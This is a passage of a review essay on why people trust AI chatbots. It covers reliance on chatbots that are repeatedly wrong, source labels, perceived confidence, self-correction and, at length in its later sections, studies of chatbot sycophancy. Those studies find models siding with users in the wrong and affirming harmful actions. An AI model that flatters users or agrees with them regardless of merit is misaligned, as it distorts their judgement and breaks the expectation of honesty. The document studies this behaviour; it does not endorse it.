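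In the third experiment, participants wrote about their own embarrassing problems with money or technology, and earned more for disclosing more. They tried to justify their behaviour 33% of the time when writing to a human and 15% of the time when writing to an AI. This is better evidence than the imagined scenarios because it records what people wrote rather than what they thought they would do.

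The experiments show that fear of judgement can draw people to AI even if they don't believe its advice is more objective. People who turn to a chatbot for fear of disapproval want to avoid being evaluated, which is different from wanting a fairer evaluation. A fair doctor can still make a patient feel ashamed, and a friend who never criticises may be biased in one's favour. According to So, the appeal would disappear if clients worried that a human might eventually see what they had told the chatbot.

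Distrust of other people may be another reason people turn to chatbots. ZDNet Korea describes a study from the Universidad de La Sabana in Colombia, in which 55 students read 30 situations and chose whether to consult an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a friend, an adult or a member of the clergy. They chose adults most often (35%), followed by AI (28%). For factual questions, such as when the light bulb was invented, they chose AI 73.8% of the time, but for moral and emotional problems they more often chose friends or adults.

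The researchers' explanation, which they call "deferred trust," is that people disappointed by others transfer their trust to AI, which seems more neutral and competent by comparison. This idea is similar to displaced distrust. Students with less trust in clergy, friends and adults were more likely to be in a group that chose AI relatively often.

The evidence is weak, though. That group had only 12 students, and even they chose adults more often than AI. ZDNet Korea's percentages for the three groups also don't match its overall figures. They imply that AI accounted for about 18% of all choices, rather than the reported 28%. Most of the students were women studying psychology or nursing, and they chose between types of adviser without receiving any advice. Perceived competence could also explain the preference for AI on factual questions, since a grandmother is unlikely to remember when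 the light bulb was invented.

People may even avoid a source whose answers they like better. In four studies, Wenger and colleagues let participants choose between replies from a human and an AI. In the first, 152 people imagined distressing events, such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died. For each event, they chose a card from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI" and received a reply from that source. Five student research assistants had written the human replies, and ChatGPT-4o had written the AI replies.

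Across the studies, participants chose humans more often. But when they chose AI, they rated its replies higher in quality, felt more heard, and thought more effort had gone into the replies. The researchers repeated the experiment with better human replies, including some written by trained crisis responders, and then with painful experiences from participants' own lives.

Participants rated only the replies they had chosen to receive, so the AI ratings came more from people who were open to AI and from situations in which they thought it would help. People who avoided the AI might have liked its replies less. The gap in ratings could therefore be larger than if everyone had read both kinds of reply, but this doesn't affect the finding that people preferred to hear from a human.

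## How trust responds when the chatbot is wrong

In the comparisons of real advisers, participants seldom learned whether the advice was right. How people react to an adviser's errors can help show why they trust it. A mistake about physics suggests that a chatbot lacks knowledge, not that it is biased. Such a mistake therefore gives people good reason to trust the chatbot less if they trust it for its knowledge, but little reason if they trust it mainly for its neutrality.

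### Four wrong answers in a row

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether people adjust to an adviser's accuracy. Participants first answered 30 questions, mostly about physics and probability, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. Each question had two possible answers, but students in a trial run got 47% right, slightly worse than guessing.

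Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. In the first three experiments, the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to make things up. Depending on the participant's group, it argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth conversation, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how many people switched to its answer.

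In Experiment 1, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. The fifth question was one they had been very unsure about, so about 40% would have switched by chance. In fact, 95% switched if the assistant had always been right before, and 61% if it had always been wrong. Experiment 2 repeated this with 128 students but gave no feedback, and the assistant's record made no difference. It persuaded 89% of people after four wrong answers and 90% after four right ones.

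Because these experiments took place at different times, Jones and colleagues combined them in Experiment 3, randomly assigning 420 students to receive feedback or not. The fifth question was now the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how many people the adviser persuaded in the fifth conversation.

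| Experiment and adviser | Feedback? | Always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, chatbot | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, chatbot | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, chatbot | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| 3, chatbot | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |
| 4, chatbot | Yes | 90% | 55% | Not tested |
| 4, human | Yes | 51% | 45% | Not tested |

When people in Experiment 3 received feedback, they relied on the previously helpful assistant 67% of the time and on the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the unhelpful assistant persuaded 48% and the helpful one 38%, but this difference could be due to chance.

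The 67% is less reassuring than it looks, because these students had been almost certain of a correct answer and gave it up on the advice of an assistant with a perfect record. They had sensibly learned from feedback to rely on an accurate source, but that feedback also made the source's first error more convincing.

Participants' opinions of the assistant did not always match their behaviour. In Experiment 1, they rated the always-wrong assistant's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, but most of them still took its advice in the last conversation. In Experiment 2, they noticed that the always-right assistant made fewer errors than the others, but they relied on all three equally. Holland, Perry and Neyedli found the opposite mismatch with their colour-judging aid, so neither measure can replace the other.

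### The same task with human advisers

In Experiment 4, Jones and colleagues recruited American adults online and gave 263 of them an adviser, either GPT-5 or another participant. Both kinds of adviser had to argue for an assigned answer, and the human advisers argued against their own view about half the time. Everyone who received advice also got feedback.

Across all five conversations, people's final answers matched the chatbot's 83% of the time and the human's 65% of the time. These figures include conversations in which the person and the adviser agreed from the start. When the adviser disagreed in the first conversation, the chatbot persuaded 83% of people and the human persuaded 50%, so the chatbot's advantage existed before either adviser had a track record.

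This looks like strong evidence that people rely on chatbots more than on humans, at least for reasoning puzzles, but much weaker evidence that their beliefs about machines are the reason. The researchers called both sources "an advisor" and did not tell people whether theirs was a human or a chatbot. Of the people who had talked to the chatbot, 94% thought it was an AI, but 53% of those who had talked to a human also thought their adviser was one. Human advisers persuaded people about as often whether they were taken for a person or a machine (51% in one group and 47% in the other). If people relied on the chatbot because they thought machines were neutral, the humans they mistook for machines should have been more persuasive than the other humans.

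The content of the messages is a better explanation. The chatbot's messages were about four times as long as the humans', and it used mathematics in 59% of conversations, compared with 13% for the humans. Even when the assigned answer was correct, human advisers said something false in 35% of conversations. One, for example, said that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. The chatbot said something false in about 5% of such conversations.

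### Why reliance started high and fell only with evidence

In Jones and colleagues' experiments, people relied heavily on the assistant from the first conversation, and when their reliance changed, it mostly fell. The researchers had expected people to be wary at first and to rely on the assistant more as it proved reliable. In Experiment 1, the half-right assistant's success rate fell from 77% in the first conversation to 54% in the fourth, and the always-wrong assistant's fell from 56% to 35%. In Experiment 4, the planned comparison found no significant increase in reliance on an assistant that was always right (83% at the start, 90% at the end). A later comparison, which accounted for true answers being easier to defend, found an increase from 74% to 90%.

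People may have relied heavily on the chatbot at first because of AI's reputation, their own experience of chatbots or the quality of the arguments. Experiment 3 helps to separate these explanations. Half its participants had no conversation and just saw a message from "The LLM Assistant" stating the supposedly correct answer. This message persuaded only 17% of them, while conversations persuaded 42%. If people had mainly been deferring to the chatbot simply because it was AI, the message alone should have worked nearly as well. But the instructions called the message's source "experimental", which may have made people more cautious.

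People relied less on the chatbot only when they received feedback, largely because they could not recognise its errors themselves. When people were 50% confident in their first answer, the chatbot was about as persuasive when it was wrong as when it was right, but when they were 90% confident, its true answers were more persuasive by about 17 percentage points. Confidence is still a poor safeguard, since 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

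Even people who resisted a wrong answer seem to have rejected only that claim, without concluding that the assistant was unreliable. In the early conversations of Experiment 3, without feedback, the assistant persuaded 81% of those who disagreed with it when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. But in the last conversation, the group that had heard only wrong answers relied on it as much as the others did.

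Users outside the laboratory seldom get feedback as clear as an "incorrect" message. Someone who takes a chatbot's career advice may wait years for the result, and then can't tell whether the advice or the economy caused it. But the participants had no money at stake and held only five short conversations, so people with more to lose might learn faster.

The experiments did not measure perceived objectivity, and they used topics in which nobody has a stake, such as the smoothness of a billiard ball. The closest measures were participants' ratings of how likely it was that the adviser's false statements were mistakes, or that they resulted from instructions to mislead. In Experiment 1, participants found both explanations about equally likely for the always-wrong assistant (5.7 for mistakes and 5.9 for instructions, compared with 4.3 and 4.2 for the always-right one), so they evidently did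 not assume that a machine's errors must be innocent. In Experiment 4, people rated the chatbot as more reliable, likeable and persuasive than the human advisers, but not as significantly less deceptive. These results suggest trust based on perceived competence more than on a belief that chatbots have no agenda.

### Accepting answers and judging them

A label that makes people accept more of a source's answers doesn't necessarily help them tell right answers from wrong ones. In the example below, which uses invented numbers, readers judge 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones.

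| Situation | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 60 | 40 | 120 |
| Trusted label | 70 | 50 | 120 |
| No label, but readers check | 80 | 20 | 160 |

The trusted label leads readers to accept 20 more answers, but they make no more correct judgements, because they accept ten more right answers and ten more wrong ones. Checking leaves the number of accepted answers at 100 but makes 40 more of the judgements correct. Psychologists measure this ability to tell right from wrong, or discrimination, with a statistic called *d′* (unrelated to the effect size *d*):

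*d′* = *z*(share of right answers accepted) − *z*(share of wrong answers accepted)

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve. A *d′* of 0 means people accept wrong answers as readily as right ones. In the example, *d′* is about 0.5 with or without the label and 1.7 with checking.

A real experiment resembled the first two rows. Fabio, Rantuccio and Bruno (2026), in *The ChatGPT source cue shapes answer acceptance in a reasoning task*, showed 103 people 30 problems with ready-made answers, half labelled "ChatGPT" and half "Computer". The researchers wrote all the answers and randomly varied which set of problems carried which label. Ten problems were simple sums with correct answers, and the other 20 were puzzles that tempt people into a mistake. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost €1.10 together and the bat costs €1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball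 costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

Participants accepted 68.0% of the answers labelled ChatGPT and 63.4% of those labelled Computer. On the puzzles, they were no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones (*d′* was slightly below zero for both labels). They accepted 54% of the wrong answers and 51% of the right ones when the label was ChatGPT, and 50% and 47% when it was Computer. These differences between the labels were small enough to be due to chance. The label clearly affected acceptance only on the simple sums, where participants accepted 98.6% of ChatGPT's correct answers and 92.4% of the computer's.

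Fabio and colleagues' result is hard to explain with the machine heuristic. Participants accepted more answers from ChatGPT than from a computer doing arithmetic, even though the computer closely fits the stereotype of a precise machine without opinions. Both sources were machines, so being a machine cannot explain the difference. Brand familiarity or a belief that ChatGPT is cleverer might explain it. The study did not compare ChatGPT with a person, so it doesn't show that people trust AI more than humans.

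### The confidence people read into a machine

People may also accept a machine's wrong answers because they think the machine is sure of them. In seven experiments reported in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026), people watched another agent make choices and rated how confident they thought it was, from 0 to 100. In the first experiment, the agent had to choose which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern. Participants thought they were watching a person in some rounds and a robot in others, but the same formulas generated both agents' speed and accuracy.

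Participants estimated the robot's confidence at 54 and the person's at 46. The gap remained when the researchers made both agents respond at a machine's speed, and when they replaced the robot with a "computer algorithm" with no picture. The gap was smaller, 63 to 59, when the agents chose which of two countries had the larger population, although all the answers in that experiment came from real people.

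Participants also used sensible cues to judge an agent's confidence. They thought it was more confident when it answered quickly, and usually when it was right. They also thought it was more confident on easier problems, but only if it got them right. But speed is a poor clue to whether a chatbot is correct, because software can produce a wrong answer as quickly as a right one.

Colombatto and Fleming tested why people saw a robot and a person as differing in confidence by changing what participants believed about accuracy. Participants first watched two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%. The researchers then made the two equally accurate, but participants still rated the formerly better one as more confident, 59 to 55. So the same choice can look more certain when people expect it to be accurate. This gap was about half the size of the original one between robot and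 person, so other beliefs about machines may also contribute.

The expectation also affected behaviour. In another experiment, participants made a choice, saw an adviser's choice and could then change their own. They changed it more often when they thought the adviser was an algorithm. In each of the first five experiments, participants rated the artificial agent as more trustworthy and competent than the person, though the two were equally accurate.

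When the task was to name the emotion on a face, however, participants saw no overall difference in confidence, trustworthiness or competence. This fits the idea that people trust machines on tasks they expect machines to do well. It could also reflect a belief that machines are objective, since reading faces seems more subjective than finding a pattern. But the experiment that isolated a cause changed only beliefs about accuracy, and the better algorithm was no more neutral than the worse one.

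None of these agents was a chatbot or explained its choices. A chatbot's wording can convey confidence, which could widen the gap, or doubt, which could narrow it.

### Friendly delivery and the decision to check

A chatbot can also gain trust by seeming less like a machine. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar had 477 people use an AI health assistant that gave false information, and varied how conversational it was. People trusted the more conversational version more. According to the researchers' analysis, it weakened the negative machine heuristic, which here included the belief that machines cannot detect emotions, and this increased trust. This happened even when the information was badly wrong, such as the claim that ginger can work better than chemotherapy against cancer (quoted in McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

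This is nearly the reverse of the "no agenda" explanation. People trusted the conversational assistant more because they stopped seeing a machine's weaknesses in it, not because they were thinking of it as neutral. Both explanations can be true, since a user might value a machine's impartiality and also like being spoken to as if by a person. But a company that wanted people to trust its chatbot for its machine-like objectivity would presumably make it less conversational, which would have reduced trust in this experiment.

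Liao and Sundar also tested ways to restore some doubt. One group saw only a warning icon, another had to click a button to check the answer, a third could choose to click it, and a fourth had no such option. Using the check made the false information seem less credible, but the icon alone was not enough. Because all the information was false, the experiment can show only that checking reduced acceptance. A tool that made people doubt everything would have done just as well, so a full test would need to include true answers.

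In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) asked 199 participants six factual questions and showed them a chatbot's answer to each, three of which were wrong. For example, the individual man-eater that has killed the most people is the Champawat tigress, but the chatbot sometimes said it was the *Anopheles* mosquito. Participants could look things up elsewhere, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

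People who could check the chatbot's answers still accepted wrong ones and rejected right ones. Some checked every time and others never did. Whether they checked depended mainly on what they already thought of chatbots, including how much they trusted them, rather than on the answer itself. Given what Jones and colleagues found, this is a problem because the people who trust chatbots most are then the least likely to get the feedback that could correct their trust.

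Participants given a warm chatbot agreed with it more when it was wrong than those given a neutral one did. Yazan and colleagues think this was probably because the participants were uncertain. Participants who consulted a second AI tended to be more accurate, while those who used ordinary web search did not. Since people chose their own sources, this doesn't prove that a second AI is the better check.

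But warmth doesn't always help a chatbot. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), a larger experiment by the same three researchers, had 407 people in the UK read about an imaginary city that needed flood barriers. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, and an assistant based on GPT-5.4 then argued that the experts had exaggerated those risks. Each participant got a warm version with praise and emojis, explanations tailored to their job or hobbies, both, or neither.

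The plain version of the assistant reduced people's confidence in the experts the most. Adding only warmth or only tailoring made the drop about 7 points smaller on a 100-point scale, but adding both left it about the same. The versions did not detectably differ in how much people trusted the assistant or in what they decided. With every version, 54% to 60% of those who had first approved the experts' budget then rejected it.

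The researchers suggest that the plain assistant may have persuaded best because it came across as cold but competent, which is close to seeming objective, while praise and tailoring may have looked like attempts to persuade. They didn't test this explanation, and participants' trust in the assistant's competence did not differ significantly between versions. The experiment also had no group that read the same counterarguments without a chatbot, so the arguments themselves may have changed people's minds.

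The assistant in the flood experiment was neither right nor wrong, because the researchers gave both sides opinions where there was no correct answer. The decisions therefore show that it influenced people, but not whether they made mistakes. Trust and reliance were again only loosely linked. Yazan and colleagues reported that people who said they knew more about AI trusted the assistant's competence less but were more likely to follow it.

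### When a chatbot corrects itself

Trust after an error also depends on who points it out. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026), 120 people chatted with Drew, a sociable chatbot that asked about their day and said it liked Italian food. Drew then told them something false about health, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later, they received a correction from Drew, a web page or a second chatbot called Dr. Kerry.

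All three corrections reduced belief in the false statement about equally. But people rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.59 out of 7 when it corrected itself, compared with 4.76 when the correction came from the web page and 4.79 when it came from Dr. Kerry (*d* ≈ 0.6). They also rated Drew's expertise higher when it corrected itself. Some said its willingness to correct a mistake made it seem more honest.

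Every participant saw an error and then a correction, so the experiment cannot show whether Drew fully restored its reputation by correcting itself or only limited the damage. Testing this would require one group that saw no error and another that saw an error without a correction. Sen and Lee mention earlier research in which people thought agents that corrected their own errors were more capable than agents that made none, but those agents were tools for a task rather than companions.

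Trust in Drew, a chatbot built to seem like a friend, recovered more because it seemed honest than because participants believed machines are impartial. Their explanations do resemble the "no agenda" idea, since a source that volunteers its own mistake doesn't seem to care about winning. But people admire the same behaviour in one another, and one participant reported forgetting that Drew was an AI.

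### Whether looking objective makes errors costlier

The machine heuristic combines a reputation for accuracy with one for impartiality, and these should have opposite effects on what an error costs.

A reputation for accuracy should make errors more damaging to trust, as in the research on algorithm aversion. Colombatto and Fleming's results fit this, since the extra confidence people attributed to the robot shrank as they watched it make mistakes. The best evidence with chatbots comes from Experiment 4 by Jones and colleagues. The share of people persuaded was 35 percentage points lower for a chatbot that had been wrong half the time than for one that had always been right, while the difference for human advisers was 6 points.

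Even after being wrong in half of its conversations, the chatbot persuaded 55% of people, about as many as the human advisers who had always been right (51%). Errors could reduce the chatbot's influence more because it had more to begin with. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may also expect software to behave more consistently than a person, and so rely more on its past performance to predict how it will do next. Or the human advisers may have gained little from being right because they explained their answers badly.

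A reputation for impartiality should instead make ordinary errors damage trust less. If a salesman gives the wrong price, the customer may suspect a trick, but if a chatbot does, the customer may just think its information is out of date. This may be one reason none of the weekly users whom Barchas-Lichtenstein and colleagues interviewed had given up chatbots over an error. But the students in Jones and colleagues' first experiment thought deliberate deception was as likely as error.

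No experiment has yet varied how impartial people think a chatbot is, shown everyone the same errors, and compared how much trust they lost. The kind of error would matter in such a test. In Birnbaum and Stegner's terms, scattered mistakes show that a source's estimates track the truth poorly, while mistakes that all favour one side show bias. Errors about spinach, forests and billiard balls are scattered, and do little harm to a chatbot's reputation for neutrality. One-sided errors would do more harm, but only if people noticed the pattern. In Glickman and Sharot's study, participants who judged moving dots underestimated how much a consistently biased algorithm had influenced them.

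## Sycophancy and the appearance of objectivity

A chatbot that takes every user's side errs in favour of whoever is asking, but each user sees only the errors in their own favour. If a man asks whether he was right to skip his sister's wedding and the chatbot agrees that he was, he doesn't see that it would have agreed with his sister too. He may therefore take its answer as an impartial judgment.

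Sycophancy and perceived objectivity could reinforce each other in this way. Agreement makes the chatbot look neutral, and its neutral image gives the agreement the weight of an outside opinion. Suppose, as an invented example, that the man thinks there is a 60% chance he was right. An impartial friend would side with him 80% of the time if he was right and 30% of the time if he was wrong. If the friend does side with him, his confidence should rise to

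0.6 × 0.8 / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.8

Suppose a man is 60% confident that he was right, and an impartial friend's agreement would justify raising that to 80%. If a chatbot sides with him 95% of the time, whether or not he was right, its agreement gives him no information, so his confidence should stay at 60%. If he trusts the chatbot's agreement as much as he would trust the friend's, he ends up 20 percentage points too confident.

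But people might also trust a chatbot because it agrees with them, and then call it objective because they trust it. Perceived objectivity would then be a result of trust rather than a cause.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 language models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, and reported that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The models responded to 3,027 requests for personal advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly, and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as copying a supervisor's signature onto unfinished work.

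For each set, the researchers calculated the share of replies taking a clear position that sided with the user. On the advice requests, humans affirmed the user 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48 percentage points higher. On the Reddit posts, the models sided with 51% of the people the forum had judged to be in the wrong. They affirmed 47% of the harmful actions.

The 49% figure is probably a difference in percentage points. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) explains that the figure combines the advice requests and the Reddit posts, and the human rate on the Reddit posts was 0%, so a relative increase couldn't be calculated for them. The human rate was 0% because the study used only posts on which the forum had ruled against the writer, so it doesn't show that people never side with someone who is in the wrong.

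The rates also leave out replies that were neutral or only implied approval. For a typical model, 885 replies to the advice requests counted. A preprint of the same research, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), also gives rates based on all replies. By that measure, most models still affirmed users more often than humans did, but two of the smaller ones explicitly approved less often than humans on the advice requests.

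Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University responded in a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (Meng, 2026). Meng accepted that the experiments showed a causal effect on users, and argued that sycophancy is a predictable result of training models on users' preferences. But Meng also questioned the comparison with humans, because popular online comments and expert replies may not reflect real social life, where humans are probably sycophantic too (quoted in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, Simanaitis, 2026).

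Cheng and colleagues agreed in their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* (2026), that no single human baseline is perfect, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, a neutral outsider, an editor and an assistant. They had chosen people with no stake in the conflict because many users expect a chatbot to be neutral, and they got similar results with paid online workers. They left open whether close friends would affirm people more or less than strangers do.

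Comparing chatbots with disinterested strangers is a sensible way to test whether chatbots are as impartial as people may think. The comparison is less useful for judging what users lose by asking a chatbot, because they would often otherwise have asked a friend who would also have taken their side.

Maier and colleagues raise the related objection that Reddit's culture encourages argument. Their donation experiment avoids this problem because chatbots and human strangers advised people in the same kind of chat. Using the classification prompts from Cheng and colleagues, they found that 87% of the chatbots explicitly or implicitly affirmed what the person planned to do, compared with 47% of the humans. None of the chatbots challenged the plan outright, and only 3% of the humans did.

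The gap between chatbots and humans therefore doesn't depend on Reddit, though this measure has its own weaknesses. It counts implicit approval, such as building advice on the person's plan, which the annotators in the Cheng and colleagues preprint could not reliably distinguish from a neutral reply. ChatGPT's much longer messages also gave it more chances to affirm the person. Much of the agreement may have been justified, since there is little reason to object to a plan such as giving half a prize to charity.

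The sums that ChatGPT recommended are better evidence that it adapted to its users. When deciding alone, it gave away the whole prize, but in the chats it suggested giving about as much as the human advisers did. Maier and colleagues think the humans' suggestions resembled what participants wanted because advisers and participants came from the same population, while ChatGPT's did because it accommodated the participants. Anyone who took its suggestion for an independent opinion was probably getting an opinion closer to their own.

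Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, used a test that needs no human baseline. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini 1,591 conflicts from the same Reddit forum twice, once from each side's point of view. Without special instructions, the model told both sides they were not at fault in 24.6% of the conflicts. Instructions to agree with the user as much as possible raised this to 62.7%, while instructions to judge claims on their merits lowered it to 19.4%. A few of these paired verdicts may be fair, since sometimes nobody is to blame.

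### What agreement does to judgement and trust

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans on how affirmation affects people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in one of four Reddit conflicts, then read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The model had hidden instructions to treat the participant's actions as either justified or unjustified.

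In all three experiments, affirmed participants felt more in the right than criticised ones, by 62% and 43% in the two with imagined conflicts and 25% in the one with live chats about real conflicts. They were also less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour, by 28% and 21% in the imagined conflicts and 10% in the real ones. The smaller effects in the live chats may be closer to ordinary use, because those participants knew both the conflict and the other person.

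Affirmation also affected what participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had read a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an affirming one. This may be because affirming replies were less likely to mention how the other person might see things.

Participants whom the chatbot affirmed trusted it more than those it criticised, but the differences were modest. In the live chats, they rated its capability 8% higher and its integrity 9% higher, and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. Cheng and colleagues found similar results regardless of people's age, personality or experience of AI.

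The experiments had no neutral chatbot. The critical version of GPT-4o had instructions to call people's actions unreasonable and morally unacceptable, whatever they described. The difference in trust could therefore mean that people trust a chatbot more for siding with them, trust it less for condemning them, or both. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and say that when they tried neutral replies, people often took them as approval.

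### The same reply from a person or an AI

Study 2b, one of the experiments with imagined conflicts, is the most relevant to whether people trust chatbots because chatbots seem objective. Its 801 participants read either an affirming or a critical reply, which the researchers said came from either another person or an AI. An AI had written all the replies in the same neutral style, so the supposed human and AI replies differed only in their label. The table shows the estimated effects in scale points. Trust ratings ran from 0 to 7 and the others from 1 to 7.

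| Outcome | Affirming reply, compared with critical | Human label, compared with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +1.55 | No significant difference |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.04 | No significant difference |
| Trust in the adviser's capability | +0.68 | +0.56 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity (moral trust) | +0.68 | +1.09 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.90 | +0.64 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.96 | +0.67 |

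People trusted an adviser labeled human more than one labeled AI on both measures. For moral trust, the label mattered more than whether the adviser took their side. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people trust machines for having no agenda, since people should rate a source with no agenda high on integrity.

Affirmation distorted people's judgement under both labels, and the size of the effect did not differ significantly between them. Cheng and colleagues conclude that scepticism about AI did not protect participants from its influence. The experiment could have missed a modest difference, but the result agrees with most of the earlier label experiments on persuasion.

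Participants also rated how objective the adviser was. The more objective they thought it was, the more affirmation reduced their willingness to make amends (interaction coefficient −0.52) and increased their feeling of being right (0.72). These coefficients measure how much the effect of affirmation changes with perceived objectivity. In a reply to Meng that Simanaitis quotes, the researchers describe this as evidence that perceptions of objectivity make sycophancy more harmful.

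But the researchers measured perceived objectivity rather than randomly assigning it, and people may call a verdict objective because they already agree with it. This could produce the same pattern. Suppose 100 people read an affirming reply and 100 read a critical one. In each group, half already feel right (6 out of 7), half already feel wrong (2 out of 7), and nobody changes their mind. Everyone calls the reply objective if it matches what they already think.

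| Average feeling of being right | Affirming reply | Critical reply | Apparent effect of affirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers who call the reply objective | 6 | 2 | +4 |
| Readers who don't | 2 | 6 | −4 |
| All readers | 4 | 4 | 0 |

In this hypothetical case, affirmation seems to strongly affect people who see the adviser as objective, although it affects no one. The real experiment was less extreme, because affirmation did change people's judgement on average. But some or all of the extra effect among people who saw the adviser as objective could have arisen this way.

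Even if perceived objectivity did increase the effect, it may have done so partly by making people take criticism more seriously. The coefficients describe the gap between affirmed and criticised readers, which widens if either flattery or criticism has more influence. If both do, a reputation for objectivity would make an honest chatbot more useful as well as making a sycophantic one more harmful.

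The main article doesn't report whether the AI label made the adviser seem more objective. If it did, and if perceived objectivity strengthens the effect of affirmation, the AI's affirmation should have distorted people's judgement more than the human's. The AI's affirmation didn't have a detectably larger effect, so either the label did little to make the adviser seem more objective or people's lower trust in AI offset the effect of seeming objective.

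### Whether users call sycophantic chatbots objective

Cheng and colleagues write that participants "frequently" described sycophantic models as objective, fair or honest. In their preprint, however, 7% of participants' texts about sycophantic AI described it as objective, unbiased or neutral, compared with 8% of those about critical AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants wrote these texts, each a few sentences about their impressions, after reading a reply or chatting with the AI, and GPT-4o classified them.

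Few people who had used a sycophantic chatbot described it as objective, and they were no more likely to do so than people who had used a critical one. Nobody had asked them about objectivity, so more of them may have thought the chatbot was objective without mentioning it. The preprint calls the analysis limited and exploratory for this reason.

Stanford reports that participants found sycophantic and non-sycophantic AIs objective "at the same rate" and suggests that they could not tell when an AI was being too agreeable. If this rate comes from the same count of people who mentioned objectivity, that suggestion is too strong. More than 90% of participants didn't mention objectivity at all, so similar rates are weak evidence about whether they noticed a difference.

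People can notice sycophancy when researchers ask about it. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) reports an experiment in which one group rated a highly sycophantic chatbot as far more sycophantic than another group rated a less sycophantic one (d = 2.32). If one person were picked at random from each group, the person with the highly sycophantic chatbot would give the higher rating about 95 times in 100. Participants mainly noticed its uncritical agreement and fawning, and to a lesser extent its excitement. The questionnaire may have drawn their attention to behaviour they would otherwise have overlooked.

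People may also notice that a chatbot agrees with them but not see this as bias, because they think the agreement is justified. Dan Jurafsky, the senior researcher on Cheng's team, told Stanford that users know models flatter them, but not that the flattery makes them more self-centred and morally dogmatic.

The wording of the replies could make agreement look like analysis. According to Stanford, the models rarely told users outright that they were right and instead used neutral, academic-sounding language. One user had pretended to his girlfriend for two years to be unemployed. The model called his actions "unconventional" and attributed them to a genuine wish to understand the relationship apart from money.

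Cheng and colleagues compared this detached style with a warm, chatty one in an experiment with imagined conflicts. The style made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, although the warm version should have had less influence if detachment gave agreement more authority. Affirmation did raise moral trust less in the warm version, but the figures in the preprint suggest that this was largely because warmth made people trust critical replies more, not because it made the flattery easier to spot.

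### Agreement and perceived bias in politics

The best evidence that agreement makes a chatbot look neutral comes from *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025). In three experiments with 3,285 participants, people rated chatbots that agreed with their political views as unbiased and chatbots that disagreed as highly biased.

*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes three experiments. In the first, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. Three groups discussed gun control with a version told to validate their views, told to question them, or given no special instructions. A control group talked about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third added Claude and Gemini,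 and varied whether the chatbot supplied facts or just agreed or disagreed.

The researchers randomly assigned people to an agreeing or disagreeing chatbot, so the difference in perceived bias must come from how the chatbots behaved, not from who chose them. Participants correctly judged the disagreeing chatbot to be biased, because it had instructions to challenge whatever they believed, but they wrongly judged the agreeing chatbot to be unbiased when it was just as one-sided.

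The model of perceived slant used earlier for news and political answers predicts this kind of asymmetry. If readers judge slant partly by distance from their own view (*k* = 0.5), a reader at +2 perceives a slant of +1 in a chatbot that shares that view and −3 in a chatbot at −2. The second seems three times as slanted, although both are equally far from the centre.

The chatbots also changed people's views. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the sycophantic chatbot made attitudes 2.68 points more extreme than in the control group, while the disagreeing one made them 2.28 points less extreme. The sycophantic chatbot also raised certainty by 4.04 points, and Rathje and colleagues found that the disagreeing one lowered it. The version of GPT-4o without instructions did not make attitudes significantly more extreme, so an ordinary chatbot may do less harm than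 one told to flatter.

One-sided facts, rather than praise, made people's views more extreme, while validation made the conversation more enjoyable. Facts can seem objective even when chosen to support one side, so a user who would distrust "you're so right" may accept five accurate statistics that all favour the same conclusion.

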